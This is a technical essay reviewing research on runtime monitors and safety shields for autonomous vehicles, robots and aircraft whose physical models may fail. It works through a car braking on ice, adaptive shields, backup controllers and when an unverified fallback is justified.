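A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a slightly wrong model from a useless one. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger et al., 2025) starts from the premise that all models are wrong and scores how well each one predicts the running system. Its monitor can also estimate the difference between two models' scores, which would help a car choose the better one when both have failed a strict check.

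Spotorno and colleagues propose a fuller scheme called HYDRA but have not yet tested it in experiments. It has a library of fixed models, each validated for certain conditions, and a component called the Governor that gives each model a weight. A separate coverage monitor checks for situations that none of the models covers, using the size of the residual, the uncertainty in the Governor's weights, and how long the problem has lasted.

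The braking car on ice shows why the weights alone are not enough. Its two models predict 19.2 m/s for a dry road and 19.5 m/s for a wet one, but the speedometer reads 19.9 m/s. With typical sensor errors of 0.1 m/s, a standard Bayesian calculation gives the wet-road model more than 99.9999% of the weight, even though both models are wrong. On a damp road where the car slows to 19.35 m/s, the weights split evenly, even though the wet-road model's stopping rule is safe there. Only the residual distinguishes the dangerous case from the harmless one. Checking whether a large residual persists then helps rule out a single bad reading.

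The alarm still needs a threshold, and very large residuals are too rare to count directly. HYDRA borrows a formula from extreme-value theory, which estimates the frequency of huge residuals from that of merely large ones:

`P(R > τ | R > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)`

R is the residual, τ is the alarm threshold, and u is a lower threshold that the test data exceed fairly often. The scale σ and the shape ξ come from fitting the data, and a larger ξ means more extreme values.

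Suppose 1% of residuals exceed u, σ is 0.05 m/s and the fitted ξ is 0.1. An alarm threshold 0.29 m/s above u then gives one false alarm in 10,000 checks, or 18 an hour. If the true ξ is 0.3, the same threshold gives 61 an hour. Spotorno and colleagues therefore call the threshold a fitted operating point, not a certified guarantee. They recommend testing it on fresh sequences and accounting for correlation between neighbouring readings.

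Conformal prediction ranks residuals from earlier drives and sets the threshold near the top, without fitting a curve. If the car has 9,999 old residuals and uses the largest as its threshold, the next one exceeds it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. This holds only if the old and new residuals are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A change from dry road to wet breaks this assumption. The detector may well raise an alarm, but the one in 10,000 bound no longer applies, and harmless new tyres might set it off repeatedly. The method also doesn't guarantee that the detector will notice any given share of new conditions.

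Some detectors use the failure of exchangeability as the signal. Kurečka and colleagues consider this generally unsuitable for their problem, because successive readings from a moving machine depend on each other even when the model is right.

### Estimating the danger instead

Whether a mismatch matters depends on how close the machine is to a safety violation. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, van der Maas and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a violation within a set number of steps. They use hidden Markov models, in which a system moves at random between states that the monitor sees only through noisy observations. They replace each transition probability with an interval learned from simulated runs, and the monitor reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals gives. States rarely visited during learning keep wide intervals,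 so the monitor's risk estimates are more conservative there.

In one test, an aircraft approaches a runway with vehicles on it. The table gives error rates averaged over all possible alarm thresholds, including some that no one would use, so only the comparison with the ideal monitor, which uses the true probabilities, is informative.

| Monitor | Missed dangers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.725 | 0.164 |
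| Interval model | 0.713 | 0.174 |
| Regression | 0.748 | 0.165 |
| Conformal | 0.383 | 0.503 |

The interval model stays close to the ideal and is slightly more cautious. The conformal monitor misses fewer dangers but raises three times as many false alarms, which Skurka and colleagues attribute to its design for systems without randomness. In another test, with two robots, an ordinary hidden Markov model underestimated the risk in almost half the runs, while the interval version almost always overestimated it.

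These results depend on a good choice of states. When the researchers withheld some of the relevant variables, the guarantee that learning converges to the truth no longer applied, and in a snakes-and-ladders game the interval monitor underestimated some risks. On the largest airport models, every method was far from the ideal. Speed may also be a problem, since one estimate in a medium-sized test took 20 ms, which is all the time available between checks at 50 checks a second. The method has no test for whether its intervals contain the truth, so it can't replace a model monitor.

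### A wrong model that passes every check

A monitor with no false alarms may still be useless, since a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms either. A nonempty set of feasible models shows only that the readings so far haven't ruled out every model.

µ-learning may even have removed the right model from the set earlier. Suppose the car brakes once on a dry road, and µ-learning removes the wet-road model. An hour later it starts to rain. The dry-road model is still in the set and passes every check while the car cruises, so the car uses the shorter dry-road stopping distance until it next brakes. The removal was correct at the time, but the safety theorem holds only if a model stays accurate for the whole trip.

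A monitor can also miss model errors that cancel out on average. In the robot's models, the chance of slipping is around 25% in both directions. A wind changes this to 5% for moves to the right and 45% for moves to the left. If the robot moves each way equally often, it still slips on 25% of its moves overall. Kurečka and colleagues show that a monitor which scores only how probable each outcome was, without regard to direction, can't detect this wind however long it runs. A monitor that uses the robot's position can detect it.

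A long run of passed checks is weaker evidence than it seems. If 180,000 independent checks pass in an hour, the true failure rate is below about one in 60,000 with 95% confidence, which still allows about three failures an hour. The bound is weaker if successive readings resemble each other, and it applies only to the conditions and commands in the sample.

### Forcing a false rejection

An attacker may want to set off the alarm. Sensor spoofing means feeding a machine false measurements. *SoK* (2022), a systematic study of such attacks on robotic vehicles, identifies 103 spoofing attack vectors. Much of the research, though, concerns attackers who want to stay hidden. In *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020) consider false data that stays within a sensor's normal noise while steering a vehicle into danger. To detect it, they look for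 patterns in errors that should be random.

An attacker who wants the car to abandon its model has an easier task, because the false data only has to be implausible. *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation* (2024) describes a failsafe in ArduPilot, open-source software for flying drones, that makes the drone land when the residuals in its position estimate exceed a threshold. Anyone who can cause large residuals can therefore force a landing. This is sometimes hazardous, but the designers chose that response in advance. In Fulton and Platzer's algorithms, the same attack could instead let the car take actions that haven't been proved safe.

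Independent sensors make it harder for a false reading to pass as evidence that no verified model fits. *Spatial-Temporal Anomaly Detection for Sensor Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) simulates a fake obstacle by overwriting a distance reading. The residual rises clearly, and it rises most for the sensor that the system compares with two others instead of one. If the wheel sensors contradict every model but a satellite speed reading agrees with the dry-road model, the wheel sensors are more likely to be wrong than that model. *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026) suggests widening the error bounds for a suspicious sensor. The alerts stay sound but become more conservative, so a doubtful reading makes the system more cautious instead of loosening its limits.

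### What an alarm permits

If a check passes, the car can rely on its proof for one more step, provided the sensors are working to specification and the controller allows for their error. A failed check is a good reason to stop claiming the guarantee, but the car may still be safe. Mitsch and Platzer show that the safety condition still holds if the prediction monitor passed on the previous step, which leaves the car some time to respond, though perhaps only one control step.

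When every model fails at once, the cause may be new physics or a bad sensor reading, since all the models rely on the same sensors. Before acting on the rejection, the car should check the reading that led to it against another sensor.

Justifying an unverified model requires evidence about that model, because rejecting the verified models does not favour any particular replacement. The unverified model might, for example, correctly predict in advance readings that the verified models got wrong. Even then, a model that has correctly predicted a second of braking on ice has not been tested on steering.

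## What can be tried before the proof is given up?

How soon a car runs out of verified models depends largely on how its designers prepared. They can supply more models or prove one controller safe for a range of conditions. Other methods revise the model while the car is in use or give the car several trusted controllers to fall back on. Each method keeps some guarantee, though often a weaker one than "never hits anything", and each relies on assumptions that can fail.

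### Proofs that change with the model

Each model added to the car's set needs a controller and a proof as well as new equations. Writing these by hand for every road surface would be slow. Fulton and Platzer proposed verification-preserving model updates, which automate much of the work. An update takes a model's safety formula and the script that proves it, and returns a changed formula with a script that proves the new version.

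This is feasible because measurements can correct a model's equations of motion, which are an assumption about the world, and a program can then derive the controller's rules again from the corrected equations and the safety condition.

The simplest update replaces a symbol with a number. The braking car's proof holds for any positive deceleration B, since no step depends on the value 8. If a test drive shows that the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the update replaces B with 5 throughout the model and the proof script.

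Other updates in the library deal with more difficult errors. One adds a disturbance to the equations and widens the controller's margins to match. Another replaces a fixed obstacle with one that moves in a circle, and the new controller avoids the whole circle. A third makes a controller less conservative by replacing a worst-case bound with a closer approximation and proving that the approximation still errs on the safe side.

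The most ambitious update needs no initial model. It takes recordings of earlier runs and a safety condition, and produces a controller, equations that fit the recordings, and a proof that the controller is safe under those equations. It works only for some linear systems, whose solutions are simple enough for a computer to settle the resulting arithmetic questions.

Designers can apply an update whenever they can guess how reality is likely to differ from a model, though the main weakness is still that the guess may be wrong. Fulton and Platzer consider updates easiest to apply at design time, because computing the new models and proofs takes a lot of processing.

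### Tapping the brakes to learn about the road

The car has to be more cautious the more models it carries, so the active version of µ-learning uses experiments to rule some of them out. It compares the models' predictions for each permitted action and, with a probability that the designer sets, chooses an action that can distinguish between them. The car with a dry-road and a wet-road model would tap its brakes early in the trip to test which model fits the road.

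Fulton and Platzer prove that such experiments eventually leave only the accurate model, with probability 1, if a demanding condition holds. In every state, and for every wrong model, there must be an action that is safe under all the models and whose result contradicts the wrong one. The braking car fails this condition whenever it stands still, because brakes have no effect at zero speed. The proof also gives no limit on how long the experiments might take.

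An algorithm that runs the first useful experiment it finds can lose the chance to run a better one. In a small example from the 2019 paper, the controller sets a quantity x to 0 or 1, once, and then observes how it changes. The candidate models give its rate of change as 0, 5, or x. If x starts at 0, it stays there whether the rate is 0 or x, so no later observation can distinguish those two models. Starting at 1 would have distinguished all three.

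### Preparation against speculation

The same paper compares µ-learning with Justified Speculative Control, which allows any action after a failed check. The task was again adaptive cruise control, but with the commanded acceleration multiplied by an unknown factor p. Each of the 1,000 training episodes lasted up to 100 steps and used a new random error that stayed constant throughout.

Fulton and Platzer used their model updates to build controllers for different values of p, and µ-learning identified during each episode which value applied. It had no crashes and earned more reward than Justified Speculative Control, which crashed 204 times, or about once every five episodes.

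This is good evidence that preparing for an error works better than improvising after it appears. But the experiment assumed that the true model was in µ-learning's set of models, so it doesn't show what happens when the set leaves it out. I would also have liked to see a comparison with a single controller proved for the worst value of p. That controller would have avoided the crashes too, and the difference in reward would have shown how much the car gained by identifying p.

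A finite set of models can fail even in conditions its designers had in mind. On the damp road where the car slows to 19.35 m/s, exact monitors reject both the dry-road and the wet-road model, so the car loses its guarantee even though the wet-road stopping rule is safe there. Adding models at finer intervals would help, but exact monitors would still reject any value between two neighbouring models.

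### One proof for every value in a range

Feng and colleagues avoid these gaps by proving a controller safe for every value between two bounds, then tightening the bounds with measurements. Their introductory example is a train whose actual acceleration a differs from the commanded acceleration u:

`a = θu + φ`

The gain θ describes how strongly the train responds to a command, and the offset φ is a constant push, such as the pull of a steady downhill slope. The train starts with only rough bounds on both. If θ is at least θ_min and φ is at most φ_max, full braking at B gives a deceleration of at least θ_min·B − φ_max, so the train is in its safe set if

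`x + v²/2(θ_min·B − φ_max) ≤ e`

Suppose a train is travelling at 20 m/s with a commanded braking limit of 8 m/s². If θ is known only to be at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.8 m/s², full braking is guaranteed to slow the train by at least 4 m/s², so it must have 50 m to stop. If measurements later show that θ is at least 0.9 and φ at most 0.2 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration rises to 7 m/s² and the train needs only 28.6 m.

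The designer must prove that better bounds can only enlarge the safe set. Otherwise, measurements could reveal that a train's brakes are weaker than assumed when the train has already passed the point where it should have started braking. Starting with pessimistic bounds rules this out.

### Spending a safety budget

The train measures the gain by comparing its acceleration under two different commands, which cancels out the offset. If a command of −2 m/s² produces −1.7 m/s² and a command of 1 m/s² produces 1.0 m/s², the estimated gain is 2.7/3, or 0.9.

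Sensor noise could have produced the same readings with a lower gain. Suppose the sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². For a lower bound that is wrong at most once in 100 million times, the train has to subtract 0.26 from its estimate of the gain, which leaves 0.64, a bound of little use. Averaging 25 separate pairs of readings shrinks the 0.26 margin to 0.05.

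The designer also sets a safety budget, which caps the shield's total probability of failure from wrong bounds. Each statistical update uses part of it. With a budget of one in a million, the train can make 100 updates that each use one in 100 million. At ten updates a second, it would use up the budget in ten seconds, so it has to choose when to update and how many readings to combine.

A learning program can make those choices, because a poor choice wastes the budget but doesn't break the guarantee. The program must choose readings without seeing their values, because otherwise it could keep only the favorable ones. It also must not reuse a reading in a later control step. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the train can keep using them indefinitely.

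The resulting theorem guarantees that a whole run is safe with probability at least 1 minus the budget, provided that the train starts inside its safe set with correct bounds and that the real train is one that the equations describe.

Feng and colleagues ran experiments on four other problems. In one, a train carries goods up and down the same hill, and in another it runs on a new track in every episode. In the third, a robot with a lamp must find a bridge at night without falling into the river. In the fourth, an aircraft must avoid another aircraft that may or may not be following the ACAS X collision avoidance rules. The table compares an adaptive shield with one that never tightens its bounds and with no shield.

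| Problem | Reward, fixed shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, no shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goods train | 5.5 | 7.0 | 8.3 | 111 |
| Varied tracks, irregular | 5.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 | 103 |
| Varied tracks, smoother but noisier sensor | 5.8 | 9.1 | 9.5 | 94 |
| Bridge at night | −5.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 4.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 987 |

No crashes occurred with either shield, during or after training. The unshielded crash counts are averages over three training runs. The adaptive shield recovered most of the reward lost with the fixed one. On the bridge problem, the fixed shield prevented the robot from learning the task at all. The extra computing never exceeded 15% of training time, in unoptimised Python code.

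The simulated trains did not crash, as the theorem predicts, because the simulators satisfied its assumptions. A real train might violate them. Suppose it learns on dry rails that θ is at least 0.9, and an hour later there are wet leaves on the track. The published algorithm replaces a bound only with a tighter one, so the train keeps relying on braking power it no longer has. µ-learning has the same weakness after it discards its wet-road model. The train's algorithm also has no model monitor to detect when the train no longer fits any model in the family.

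Feng and colleagues partly solve this problem for the trains on varied tracks by treating the slope as an unknown function of position that can't change by more than a set amount per metre. A measurement gives a tight bound on the slope at one spot, and the bound loosens as the train moves away. This works very well for slopes. Doing the same for grip would require a limit on how suddenly grip can change, and at a patch of leaves or ice it may change too suddenly for any such limit to be useful.

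### Learning how likely each outcome is

If designers can't write equations with a few unknown numbers, they may still be able to list what could happen after each action. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) start from such a list and estimate each outcome's probability. Their program counts the outcomes the learner encounters and gives each probability an interval, which narrows as data accumulates. Every 1,000 episodes, it computes a new shield from the intervals.

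With the standard settings, the shield permits an action if the learner could then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 95%, even under the worst probabilities in the intervals. When no action meets this threshold, the shield permits the action with the highest estimated safety and any others within one percentage point of it. This is a much more sensible rule for such cases than the one in Justified Speculative Control.

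Before its first update, the shield uses this fallback most of the time, because with no data every action looks dangerous. In four of the five test environments, it needs the fallback much less after one or two updates, except with an estimator that requires more data. In the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another that changes altitude at random, the shield still relies mostly on the fallback.

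The aircraft's final policy also has the worst safety record, with 8.3% of episodes unsafe, averaged over 100 training runs. The rates in the other environments are 4.5, 3.9, 3.6 and 0%. These rates cover whole episodes and don't separate out the violations that followed a use of the fallback. In the two environments where unshielded learning did worst, the shield reduced the rate from 99.2% to 3.9% and from 40.1% to zero.

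That zero depends on the shield's lookahead. The learner chooses between a safe road and a risky one with a higher reward, each 100 steps long. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield permits the risky road, and the final policy is unsafe 40.1% of the time, the same as without a shield.

Training also includes actions that no shield has checked. On 5% of steps, the learner picks at random from all actions, because a cautious shield would otherwise block the experiments needed to show that an action is safe. When Brorholt and colleagues limited the random choices to permitted actions, the learner tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route. An aircraft episode lasts 20 steps, so about 64% of episodes include at least one unchecked choice. At the same rate, a car making ten decisions a second would take a random action every two seconds on average, so this kind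 of training is tolerable only in a simulator.

The method assumes that the list of outcomes is complete and that their probabilities don't change. If "the wheels lock" isn't on the list of results of braking, the shield will never assign it a probability, however much data it has.

### Repairing an assumption after it fails

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, let the program rewrite the shield's assumptions about its environment. They express the shield's requirements in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The specification lists these assumptions and what the system guarantees if they hold.

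One example is a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and it must be off after methane appears, because of the risk of explosion. The designer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

A checker detects the violation and pauses the learner's normal operation. A second program then searches for weaker assumptions that allow for what happened. In the mine, it can delete the assumption that failed. It then finds that the guarantees are no longer achievable, so it weakens one of them, and the pump is now required to run only when the water is high and there is no methane. Finally, it builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

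In tests where methane and high water coincided, learners with the adaptive shield satisfied the repaired rules every time, while learners with fixed shields never did. A conventional controller built from the repaired rules also complied every time, but it scored lower, at −1,018 against −765 for the adaptive shield.

The other test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers before its oxygen runs out. Partway through a dive, the oxygen began to fall twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repair allowed for both rates and dropped the requirement to reach divers at certain depths. With the repair, the submarine never ran out of oxygen, while fixed shields based on the original rate failed almost every time. Its average score was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that had the repaired rules from the start.

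Perfect compliance here means following rules that the program had just relaxed. Letting the mine flood during a methane leak may well be the right decision, but someone has to decide in advance that an explosion is worse than a flood, as Georgescu and colleagues did for this mine.

The machine can also provably continue from its current state under the repaired specification, but the procedure can ensure this by weakening the guarantees until it is true. If every stronger repair fails, the only guarantee left is one that holds whatever the machine does, which amounts to giving up the proof. The repair log still records which assumption failed and which guarantees the procedure removed.

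For the braking car, the equivalent repair would change "the brakes deliver 8 m/s²" to "the brakes deliver 8 or 5 m/s²". If the car is 25 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, it may need 40 m to stop, so the program would also have to weaken "never hit the obstacle". A simulation can pause until the repair finishes, but the car has to act in the meantime, and Georgescu and colleagues warn that repeated repairs or large specifications could make the process slow. Their logic also requires a finite list of states, which suits oxygen levels in a game better than the motion of a skidding car.

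### More than one trusted backup

A machine can also keep its models and choose from a larger set of trusted controllers. A car might have one backup that brakes in its lane and another that brakes while steering onto the hard shoulder. If a lorry is parked ahead, the shoulder manoeuvre may still work after it is too late to stop in the lane.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, extend the Simplex architecture with maps of the states from which each backup can safely recover. Before deployment, they compute a separate map for each narrow range of conditions. During operation, the software selects the ranges that could apply while the backup is recovering, and accepts only states that appear in all the corresponding maps.

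The software accepts the unverified main controller's next command only if at least one backup could recover from the state that command is predicted to produce. Otherwise, it rejects the command and uses the last backup that passed this test. It may then switch to a backup that recovers faster if the robot is already within that backup's map. The main controller regains control once the robot has returned to a smaller region around its intended path.

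The test machine is a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path, and the condition that varies is how sharply the path curves. The robot's backups are two configurations of the same path-following method. The architecture kept the robot safe when the researchers injected faults, and it supervised a main controller trained by imitation. The checks took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time available in each control step.

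The maps cover only the conditions that the designers chose, so a bend sharper than any they cover leaves the robot with no proved recovery. Adding backups helps most when they fail for different reasons, because backups that share an assumption can fail together. Both configurations could fail on a slippery pavement, much as both of the car's manoeuvres would fail on ice.

Even within the chosen range, part of the safety margin came from testing. Looking one control step ahead was enough in a simulation that matched the equations. Jäger and colleagues used a more realistic simulation, which included effects the equations left out, to find how much further ahead the robot needed to look, and then checked the answer on the real robot.

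### Could the car prove a new model on the road?

The car could avoid much of this preparation if it were able to write a new model and prove a controller safe while driving. How realistic that is depends on what has changed.

Changing the value of B is easy because the stopping rule is already proved for every positive B. The car can replace 8 with 5 and use the result immediately. The adaptive shields do something similar at each control step, and evaluating a formula can be done well within a deadline.

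New equations are harder. For the adaptive shields, Feng and colleagues had 32 statements to prove. Software could prove 27 with little or no human help. Each of the other five could take an experienced user up to an hour, which is fast enough between trips but far too slow between two control steps.

Some systems search for proofs during operation, using equations they already have. They calculate every state the machine could reach over the next few moments and check that none is dangerous. Jäger and colleagues point out that these calculations may not finish in time on a vehicle's processor, and that precise versions for complicated motion usually run offline. One design they describe switches to a stored safe plan if the proof is late. An average proof time of ten milliseconds doesn't help if the difficult cases take a minute, since those may well be the emergencies.

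Repeated proving during training is more practical. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020), a program improves its shield as the learner improves, with a new proof each time. Shield updates took between 56 seconds and 7.7 hours per training run, depending on the task. The program verified only the simple shield, because the best tools of the time couldn't verify one of the neural networks within half an hour. Newer tools may be much faster. Anderson and colleagues also kept the worst-case model of the environment fixed, so they proved each new controller safe only under the original model.

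None of these systems produces a proof for unforeseen equations of motion within a tenth of a second. Faster provers may change that, but the car would still have to estimate the new equations from measurements first. If each speed reading could be wrong by 0.1 m/s, a tenth of a second of braking determines the deceleration only to within 2 m/s². Half a second narrows this to 0.4 m/s², but by then a car that started at 20 m/s has travelled almost 10 m.

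Even with perfect sensors and an instant proof, a car might discover weak brakes too late to stop. Suppose it starts braking at 20 m/s, 30 m from the obstacle, and learns after a tenth of a second that its brakes deliver 5 m/s². It now has 28 m left and needs 38 m to stop. The new proof is correct but applies only to cars that start with enough room, which this one lacks. The same proof would have protected the car if the car had followed the 5 m/s² rule from the beginning and relaxed it only after testing the brakes.

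## When is an unproven model better than stopping?

A car that detects too late how weak its brakes are still has to issue a command. It can brake to a stop, hold its course, hand control to a person, or follow an unverified model. None of the first three is proven safe in these conditions. The braking proof assumed a stronger deceleration than the car can now achieve, and holding course is a bad choice if there is an obstacle ahead. Mitsch and Platzer call their fail-safe action verified, but its proof covers the real machine only if the machine deviates from the model by no more than a known limit.

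The choice is therefore between several unproven actions and depends on the evidence for each. By default, the evidence strongly favors braking because engineers have far more experience with it than with emergency swerves, other drivers expect it, and it lowers the speed of a crash even on ice.

Handing over to a person takes time, and the machine has to do something in the meantime. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites first experiments on highly automated inland vessels, which suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, and survey results in the order of minutes for merchant ships. A driver already watching the road would react much faster. But a car at 20 m/s covers 400 m in 20 seconds, so a remote operator who needs that long can't help with an obstacle 60 m away.

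### Machines that can rest and machines that can't

Stopping is a good choice when a machine has a safe resting state, one in which it stays safe without doing anything further. Hobbs and colleagues point out that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest in a safe place. Once a car has stopped, its safety no longer depends on the figure used for its braking, but it still depends on where the car is. A car stopped on a railway crossing is in danger, and ice that allows 2 m/s² of braking on level ground can't hold a parked car on a slope steeper than about 20%.

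*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) makes stopping the first fallback. When no action passes the robot's safety checks, the robot performs a braking manoeuvre that its designers have verified in advance for every state in its operating range. The later fallbacks are to reverse to the last state that offered an acceptable action, to plan again with more candidate actions, and to ask a human to take over remotely. This order is sensible, but it assumes that the braking manoeuvre is always available. That assumption fails when a car's measured braking deceleration is 2 m/s² instead of the expected 8 m/s².

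A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air. The closest equivalent Hobbs and colleagues describe is a loiter circle, which the aircraft can repeat safely. Staying on the circle takes lift, power and working controls, so if the aerodynamic model has failed, the proof that the circle is safe no longer holds either. Hobbs and colleagues add that predictions of a recovery may become more sensitive to noise the longer the recovery lasts. An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, so its controller may have to predict much further ahead than the few seconds a car takes to brake to a stop.

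Spacecraft are a case in between. Hobbs and colleagues work out paths on which one spacecraft can circle another without using its thrusters. On such a path, a wrong model of the thrusters does no harm, because gravity alone keeps the spacecraft there. How useful a resting state is therefore depends on which part of the model is wrong.

Even a fixed emergency response can be used only under certain conditions. The F-16's automatic pull-up must not start when the aircraft is flying too slowly or when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle. The designers left recovery in those states to the pilot. An aircraft without a pilot can't hand over control or stop, so in those states it has to take some unproved action. The case for an unverified fallback is strongest for machines like this.

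An unproven model can also be reasonable for a machine that is able to stop. A vessel can hold its position, but that is a poor choice next to a burning boat. Christensen and colleagues built a system that draws numbered short paths on a camera image and uses a vision-language model, which interprets pictures and text together, to pick one or stay put. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, its choices matched human judgement better than simple geometric rules such as "keep station" or "keep course", and it kept the vessel further from fires. Nobody has proved the model safe, but it chooses only among paths that another component has already checked for open water, and the operator can override it at any time. Its role is much narrower than the free choice of action in Justified Speculative Control.

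### A car on ice

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has proofs for two models, which assume it brakes at 8 and 5 m/s². It brakes on ice and measures a deceleration of 2 m/s², which contradicts both models. A stationary obstacle is 150 m ahead.

If the car also carries a coarser proved model, it has no reason to use an unverified one. Fulton and Platzer give an example in which an unknown disturbance of at most d_max works against the brakes. The car can stop in time if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

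`v²/2(B − d_max)`

With B at 8 m/s² and d_max at 6.5 m/s², the guaranteed deceleration is 1.5 m/s² and the stopping distance is 133 m. The measured 2 m/s² fits this model, so the proof still holds and the car can stop with about 17 m to spare. The guarantee fails only if the ice ahead reduces deceleration below 1.5 m/s².

With 120 m left, the coarser model no longer guarantees that the car will stop in time, but braking is still clearly the best command. If the grip stays the same, the car stops after 100 m. If the deceleration drops to 1.5 m/s², the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. Losing the guarantee is not by itself a reason to try something else.

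If the car brakes with 60 m left, it hits the obstacle about 3.7 seconds later at about 12.6 m/s. It could instead steer around the obstacle, but none of its verified models covers that manoeuvre. Tyres share their grip between braking and steering, so a car that uses all its grip to steer barely slows down. If the swerve fails, the car hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s.

Assume that harm grows with the square of the impact speed, as kinetic energy does. Braking then costs 160 units of harm. A successful swerve costs nothing and a failed one costs 400. If p is the chance of success, swerving is better when

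`(1 − p) × 400 < 160`

which means that p must be above 60%. Nobody has validated that figure for real crashes. It also counts a swerve as successful only if the car hits nothing else, and a pedestrian whom braking would never have endangered might reasonably object to the whole calculation.

How often the swerve has to succeed depends heavily on what we assume about harm. If harm is proportional to speed, the swerve has to succeed only 37% of the time, but if harm grows with the fourth power of speed, it has to succeed 84% of the time. If every collision counts the same, even a 1% chance of success is enough. The safety condition in a formal proof treats all collisions the same, so a learner penalized only for violating it would try a swerve with a 1% chance of success and accept a much harder impact in the other 99% of cases.

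With the squared assumption, the required success rate equals the distance left divided by the stopping distance. The table gives this rate for several distances, and roughly how far the car could move sideways before it reaches the obstacle if its tyres grip as well in steering as in braking.

| Distance left | Impact speed when braking | Success rate a swerve needs | Possible sideways movement |
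|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 6.3 m/s | over 90% | 20 m |
| 60 m | 12.6 m/s | over 60% | 9 m |
| 30 m | 16.7 m/s | over 30% | 2.3 m |
| 20 m | 17.9 m/s | over 20% | 1 m |

The closer the car ahead is, the less braking achieves, so a swerve is worth trying even with a lower chance of success. But the car also has less room to steer. A car about 1.8 m wide has to move at least that far sideways to clear another car directly ahead, so at 20 m the swerve can't work.

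The car can start braking at 60 m and decide later whether to swerve. After 30 m of braking, it has slowed to 16.7 m/s and can still move about 3.2 m sideways in the remaining 30 m. The loss from a failed swerve drops from 400 units to 280, and the required success rate falls to 43%. The car also gets another 1.6 seconds of readings. In this example, at least, it makes sense to brake while the software evaluates the alternative.

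The example also shows a gap in the rule for the last resort. Fulton and Platzer would consider an unverified model only when no verified model fits. At 60 m, a car with the coarser model still has a verified model that fits, since 2 m/s² is within that model's limits, but the car has no proven action left. A better test is whether any verified model that fits still provides an action with a proof.

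### The case for acting without a proof

Fulton and Platzer argue that once a model has failed, its restrictions are no longer justified, even those on actions that the model classes as unsafe. Fulton and colleagues later explained that a rule such as "accelerate only if 27.5 m remain" comes from solving the equations of motion. If those equations don't describe the car, the rule is wrong too, and the safety system should not keep enforcing it.

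This proves less than it seems to, because a wrong rule can be too lax as well as too strict. If the brakes deliver 2 m/s², the car should accelerate only when at least 104 m remain, so the 27.5 m rule is far too lax and needs tightening. Dropping a rule helps only when it was too strict, as with the forbidden turn on Platzer's slide. A failed check alone doesn't show whether the rule was too strict or too lax.

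Refusing to use an unproven model can also be dangerous. Suppose a car on ice can't avoid an obstacle by braking or accelerating, but might avoid it by steering. If its software rules out steering because nobody has proved it safe, the car will certainly crash.

Worst-case reasoning doesn't help the car choose between braking and swerving, because the ice ahead might have no grip, in which case both end in a crash at 20 m/s. Fulton and Platzer say that a safety analysis must include a disturbance even if its probability is only 5%, since it could still occur on a long drive. That is right for a proof, but this choice requires probabilities, and the car has little evidence for estimating them in these conditions.

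### What survives when a model fails

A model makes many assumptions at once, and a failed check shows only that at least one of them is wrong. The monitor in Fulton and Platzer's braking example checks that the obstacle has stayed where it was and that the car's position and speed have changed as predicted. Their algorithms use only the overall result, but checking each part separately would give more information about which assumptions are wrong.

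On the ice, the car slows from 20 to 19.8 m/s in a tenth of a second, while the 8 m/s² model predicted 19.2. Whatever the brakes do, the distance covered should equal the average speed multiplied by the time, which is 1.99 m. If the range sensor measures the same distance, the geometry is still consistent with the readings and the error is in the braking figure. The car can then use a new figure in the stopping rule without a new proof, though it is still a guess that the ice will keep providing 2 m/s².

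Fulton and Platzer see value in a model even after it has failed. They call explicit models of the environment "the only lifeline available when model deviation occurs", because a system without one can neither detect the deviation nor correct for it. That view is hard to reconcile with an algorithm that drops every restriction after one failed check. Their experiment, which rewarded a learner for returning to the model's predictions, also suggests that a refuted model can still be a useful guide, although the effect was small.

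For the car on ice, the system could use the geometry that is still valid to rule out some of the unverified model's proposals. Accelerating would bring the car to the obstacle sooner, and a wall blocks the way on the left. The unverified model would then select only from the remaining actions. Those actions might still be unsafe, but the check would exclude some of the worst ones with little downside.

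It is hard to tell which parts of the model are still accurate. Readings from braking don't test the steering, and because both depend on the same tyres, an error in the model of one makes an error in the model of the other more likely. Even the most basic assumptions can fail. In the highway simulator that Prebet and colleagues used, a "brake" command could make the car speed up. Each part of the model that the car still relies on therefore needs its own check, and passing it shows only that nothing has contradicted that part so far.

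### Little data and unreliable confidence

An unverified fallback takes over in conditions that the designers of the verified models didn't cover. If the fallback is a learned model, its training data probably includes few examples of those conditions, so it is used where the evidence for its predictions is weakest.

Braking hasn't been tested on this particular ice either, but the car has just measured how well it brakes and has no measurement of how well it steers. Manufacturers would do better to train the fallback on a skid pan, because the behaviour of tyres on ice is fairly easy to test but hard to describe in equations that allow formal proofs. This training would still cover only the conditions that someone thought to recreate.

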